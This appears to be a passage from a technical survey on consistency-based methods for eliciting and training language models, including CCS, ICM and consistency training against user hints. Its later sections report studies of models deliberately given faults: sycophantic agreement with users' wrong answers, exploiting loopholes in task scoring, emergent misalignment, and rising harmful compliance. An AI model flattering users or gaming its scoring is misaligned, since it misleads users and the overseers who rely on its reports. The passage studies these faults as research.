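An early attempt to find true answers from consistency alone was contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It leaves the model's weights as they are and trains a probe on its internal activations. The researcher completes each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and records the activations at the last token. Subtracting the average of each group removes most of the difference that comes from the words themselves. The probe then turns the two sets of activations into probabilities, p₊ and p₋, and training minimizes

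(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence, because without it the probe could answer 0.5 to everything. For the two claims about the plumber, the formula gives these values.

| "Runs a company" | "Does not" | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
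| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The confidence term breaks the tie between 0.7/0.3 and 0.5/0.5 by rewarding confidence in either answer, so it rewards 0.3/0.7 equally. The method can separate statements into two groups without showing which group is true, so researchers evaluating it typically use whichever direction scores better.

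The groups may have nothing to do with truth. A single probe has to work for the whole dataset, and Burns and colleagues hoped that truth would be the feature that best separated the pairs. But many features take opposite values on a statement and its negation. According to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS could instead pick out whether a statement agreed with a character mentioned in the prompt.

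### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) also requires each label a model assigns to be easy to predict from all the others. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) have a pretrained model label a set of examples this way, so that the model in effect uses its own answers as precedents for one another. The aim is to bring out an idea the model already has, such as mathematical correctness, without any human labels.

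For a set D of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

U(D) = α Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum measures mutual predictability. I(D) counts pairs of labels that break a simple logical rule, such as the rule that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be right. The coefficient α sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a model labels three forum posts. If the labels follow a clear pattern, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 after reading the other two, so the log probabilities sum to 3 ln 0.9, or −0.32. If the labels follow no pattern it recognizes, the probabilities might be 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and the sum falls to −2.63. Marking every post "Remove" might give 0.95 for each label and a sum of −0.15, the best of the three, even though it doesn't distinguish between the posts. The logical rules are meant to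 exclude such solutions, but they can do so only if they require some of the labels to differ.

Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm builds one gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to an earlier one, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the rest.
3. It repairs any contradictions by choosing the consistent pair of labels with the highest score.
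4. It keeps the new labels if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps them anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

The search can return to earlier examples and correct early mistakes. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. In the running-sum experiments on self-conditioning, by contrast, a model's wrong answers stayed in its context. The procedure is a little like reflective equilibrium, since it revises individual judgments until they fit together, but it has no written principles to revise alongside them.

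Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the labels. The tasks were to recognize correct solutions to school math problems (GSM8K), recognize true answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows the percentage accuracy of CCS and of models fine-tuned on labels from three sources.

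| Task | CCS | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| Blog posts | not tested | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 |

The reference labels were the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they were single human judgments. ICM did nearly as well as the correct answers and better than the human judgments. On the blog posts, where Wen and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 60 per cent, ICM brought out an ability that people could not have taught the model by labelling examples themselves.

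They also used ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs of responses labelled by ICM, then used it to score the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. These scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they are not an independent measure of quality. Anthropic had earlier reported a stronger result for an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which a preference model favoured over its human-supervised counterpart.

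*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why labels that predict one another should be accurate. It defines coherence as the joint probability of a model's behaviours in different situations, and points out that the most coherent behaviours take the least information to describe, given what the model has already learned. A preference for coherence therefore acts like a preference for simple explanations, which can stop a model from overfitting a small set of labels. But in this theory coherence is an aid to learning from labelled data, as it is in Pres and colleagues' joint objective. The theory doesn't guarantee that the most coherent set of answers is true.

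### Which idea do the labels express?

Wen and colleagues designed a task that ICM should fail. They paired poems so that one in each pair mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun isn't part of what the model has learned about good poems. An operator with an unusual rule about home addresses could have the same problem. ICM's labels might be consistent with one another but follow a different policy from the operator's.

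A more dangerous failure happens when a misleading feature is more prominent to the model than the intended one. Canavan and colleagues tested this by adding misleading features to pairs of mathematics solutions, one right and one wrong. In one version, the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, and in another, the randomly chosen solution had extra punctuation. They also used political statements that a model could sort by truth or by political leaning, and most methods sorted them by leaning even when the prompt asked about truth.

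Two other conditions caused problems: uneven numbers of true and false items, and questions whose answers the model could not know. Standard tests contain similar numbers of true and false items, but a collection of computer commands to be checked for malicious code might be almost entirely harmless. For unknowable answers, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with statements of political values. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. No method they tried did reliably well under any of the three conditions. Combining several methods, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, helped only partly.

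Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and a relative of ICM that needs less compute, but not ICM itself. The relative labels some examples, puts them in the context to label the examples again, and repeats this several times. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had compared such simple methods with ICM on ICM's original datasets in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Canavan and colleagues, several of whom worked on both studies, say the relative's labels were about as accurate as ICM's. ICM may therefore share the relative's weaknesses, but ICM's logical rules and search could also make a difference.

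Choosing between coherent sets of answers is even harder for moral questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applied ICM to three moral datasets because reliable labels are hard to construct when people hold different moral views. But the same disagreement makes the result hard to check. Two opposed moral outlooks can each be coherent, and the algorithm will tend to favour the one the model can predict more easily. It could therefore favour a prejudice that runs consistently through the pretraining data.

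### Training answers to ignore a user's hints

A narrower use of consistency is to stop a model from changing its answer to please the user. Chua and colleagues proposed bias-augmented consistency training for this in 2024. It starts with a clean prompt, such as a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. A second version adds a hint, in which the user says they think the answer is 14 and asks whether this is right. The model answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning teaches it to give the same answer to the second version.

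In 2025, Irpan and colleagues extended the idea to the model's internal activations. Their method, activation consistency training, records the residual stream at every layer while the model reads the clean prompt. It then adjusts the weights to minimize the squared distance between these fixed activations and the ones the model produces when it reads the prompt with the hint.

Neither method needs anyone to supply the right answer, because both use the model's own answer to the clean prompt instead. This means they can at best make the model as accurate with a misleading hint as it is without one. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time without a hint and 60 per cent with a misleading one, perfect training would raise the second figure to 95. A model that is right only 40 per cent of the time without a hint would still be right only 40 per cent of the time with one. The methods therefore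 make good behaviour more stable in a model that usually answers well without pressure.

### When consistency training increases sycophancy

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested how consistency training affects models that already behave badly. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To produce sycophancy, they trained models to confirm users' correct answers to divisor problems. Many of these models also confirmed wrong answers.

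Five of the methods had the model generate answers, then fine-tuned it on selected or revised versions. For example, one kept the most probable of three answers, and another had the model improve its own draft. The remaining two methods came from Chua's and Irpan's teams, and the table shows how much each changed the rate of bad behaviour on average, in percentage points.

| Fault | Matching activations | Matching answers |
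|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in a task's scoring | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on irrelevant cues in reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The same training that greatly reduced two other faults made sycophancy worse. Training models to match activations reduced sycophancy in 10 per cent of runs. Training them to match answers reduced it in 35 per cent, though with 20 runs that figure could be due to chance. Across all the methods, sycophancy fell in a quarter of runs, while emergent misalignment fell in 72 per cent.

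Africa and Mani attribute the apparent contradiction with the earlier work on hints to a difference in the starting models. Irpan's team used ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts are usually not sycophantic. In Africa and Mani's models, the answers to clean prompts often contained the fault already, so the training copied it into the answers it was supposed to improve.

Selecting a model's highest-scoring answers can also strengthen a fault. Suppose half of its answers are sycophantic and these always score higher than the honest ones. Choosing the best of three then gives a sycophantic answer 87.5 per cent of the time, because an honest answer is chosen only when all three are honest. If the score is unrelated to sycophancy, the rate stays at 50 per cent. Africa and Mani proved the general rule, then measured how closely scores were related to bad behaviour and found that the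 relation was mostly weak. In one test on exploiting loopholes, training on a single unselected answer worked about as well as choosing among many.

They conclude that most of the effect comes simply from training a model on its own output. This fits their finding that models exploited loopholes less, by 7.1 points, after fine-tuning on a single most likely answer to each prompt. It fits sycophancy less well, because the same training lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points, while keeping the most probable of three answers raised it by 4.2 points and having the model revise its draft raised it by 7.8. Selection or revision therefore seems to matter for sycophancy in particular.

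Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training makes a fault grow if it is coherent and shrink if it is brittle. Their sycophantic models nearly always praised the user and agreed, while their models that exploited loopholes did so in many different ways, so the training would preserve the sycophancy and break up the loophole exploitation. As evidence, they report that the answers of a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for loopholes as for sycophancy. But comparing two models doesn't directly measure how stable one model's behaviour is when its prompt changes.

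The danger may be smaller for instruction-tuned models. In Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions but hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned ones. The faults were also artificial, and the sycophancy test covered only one kind of arithmetic. However, harmful compliance on StrongREJECT rose in 489 of 494 runs, from almost zero to an average of 0.113. This side effect would be easy to miss in an evaluation that measured only consistency.

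Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce sycophancy before they train for consistency, and to test for harmful behaviour again afterwards. The order matters because consistency training changes the weights, so a mistake that it makes consistent can appear in every conversation, whereas a mistaken answer in one conversation can affect later answers only while it stays in the context.

Training the forum's assistant to ignore moderators' opinions would make it give both moderators the same ruling on the plumber's post. That ruling would be the one it already tended to give when nobody expressed a view, so the operator should decide whether it is right before training the assistant to give it consistently.
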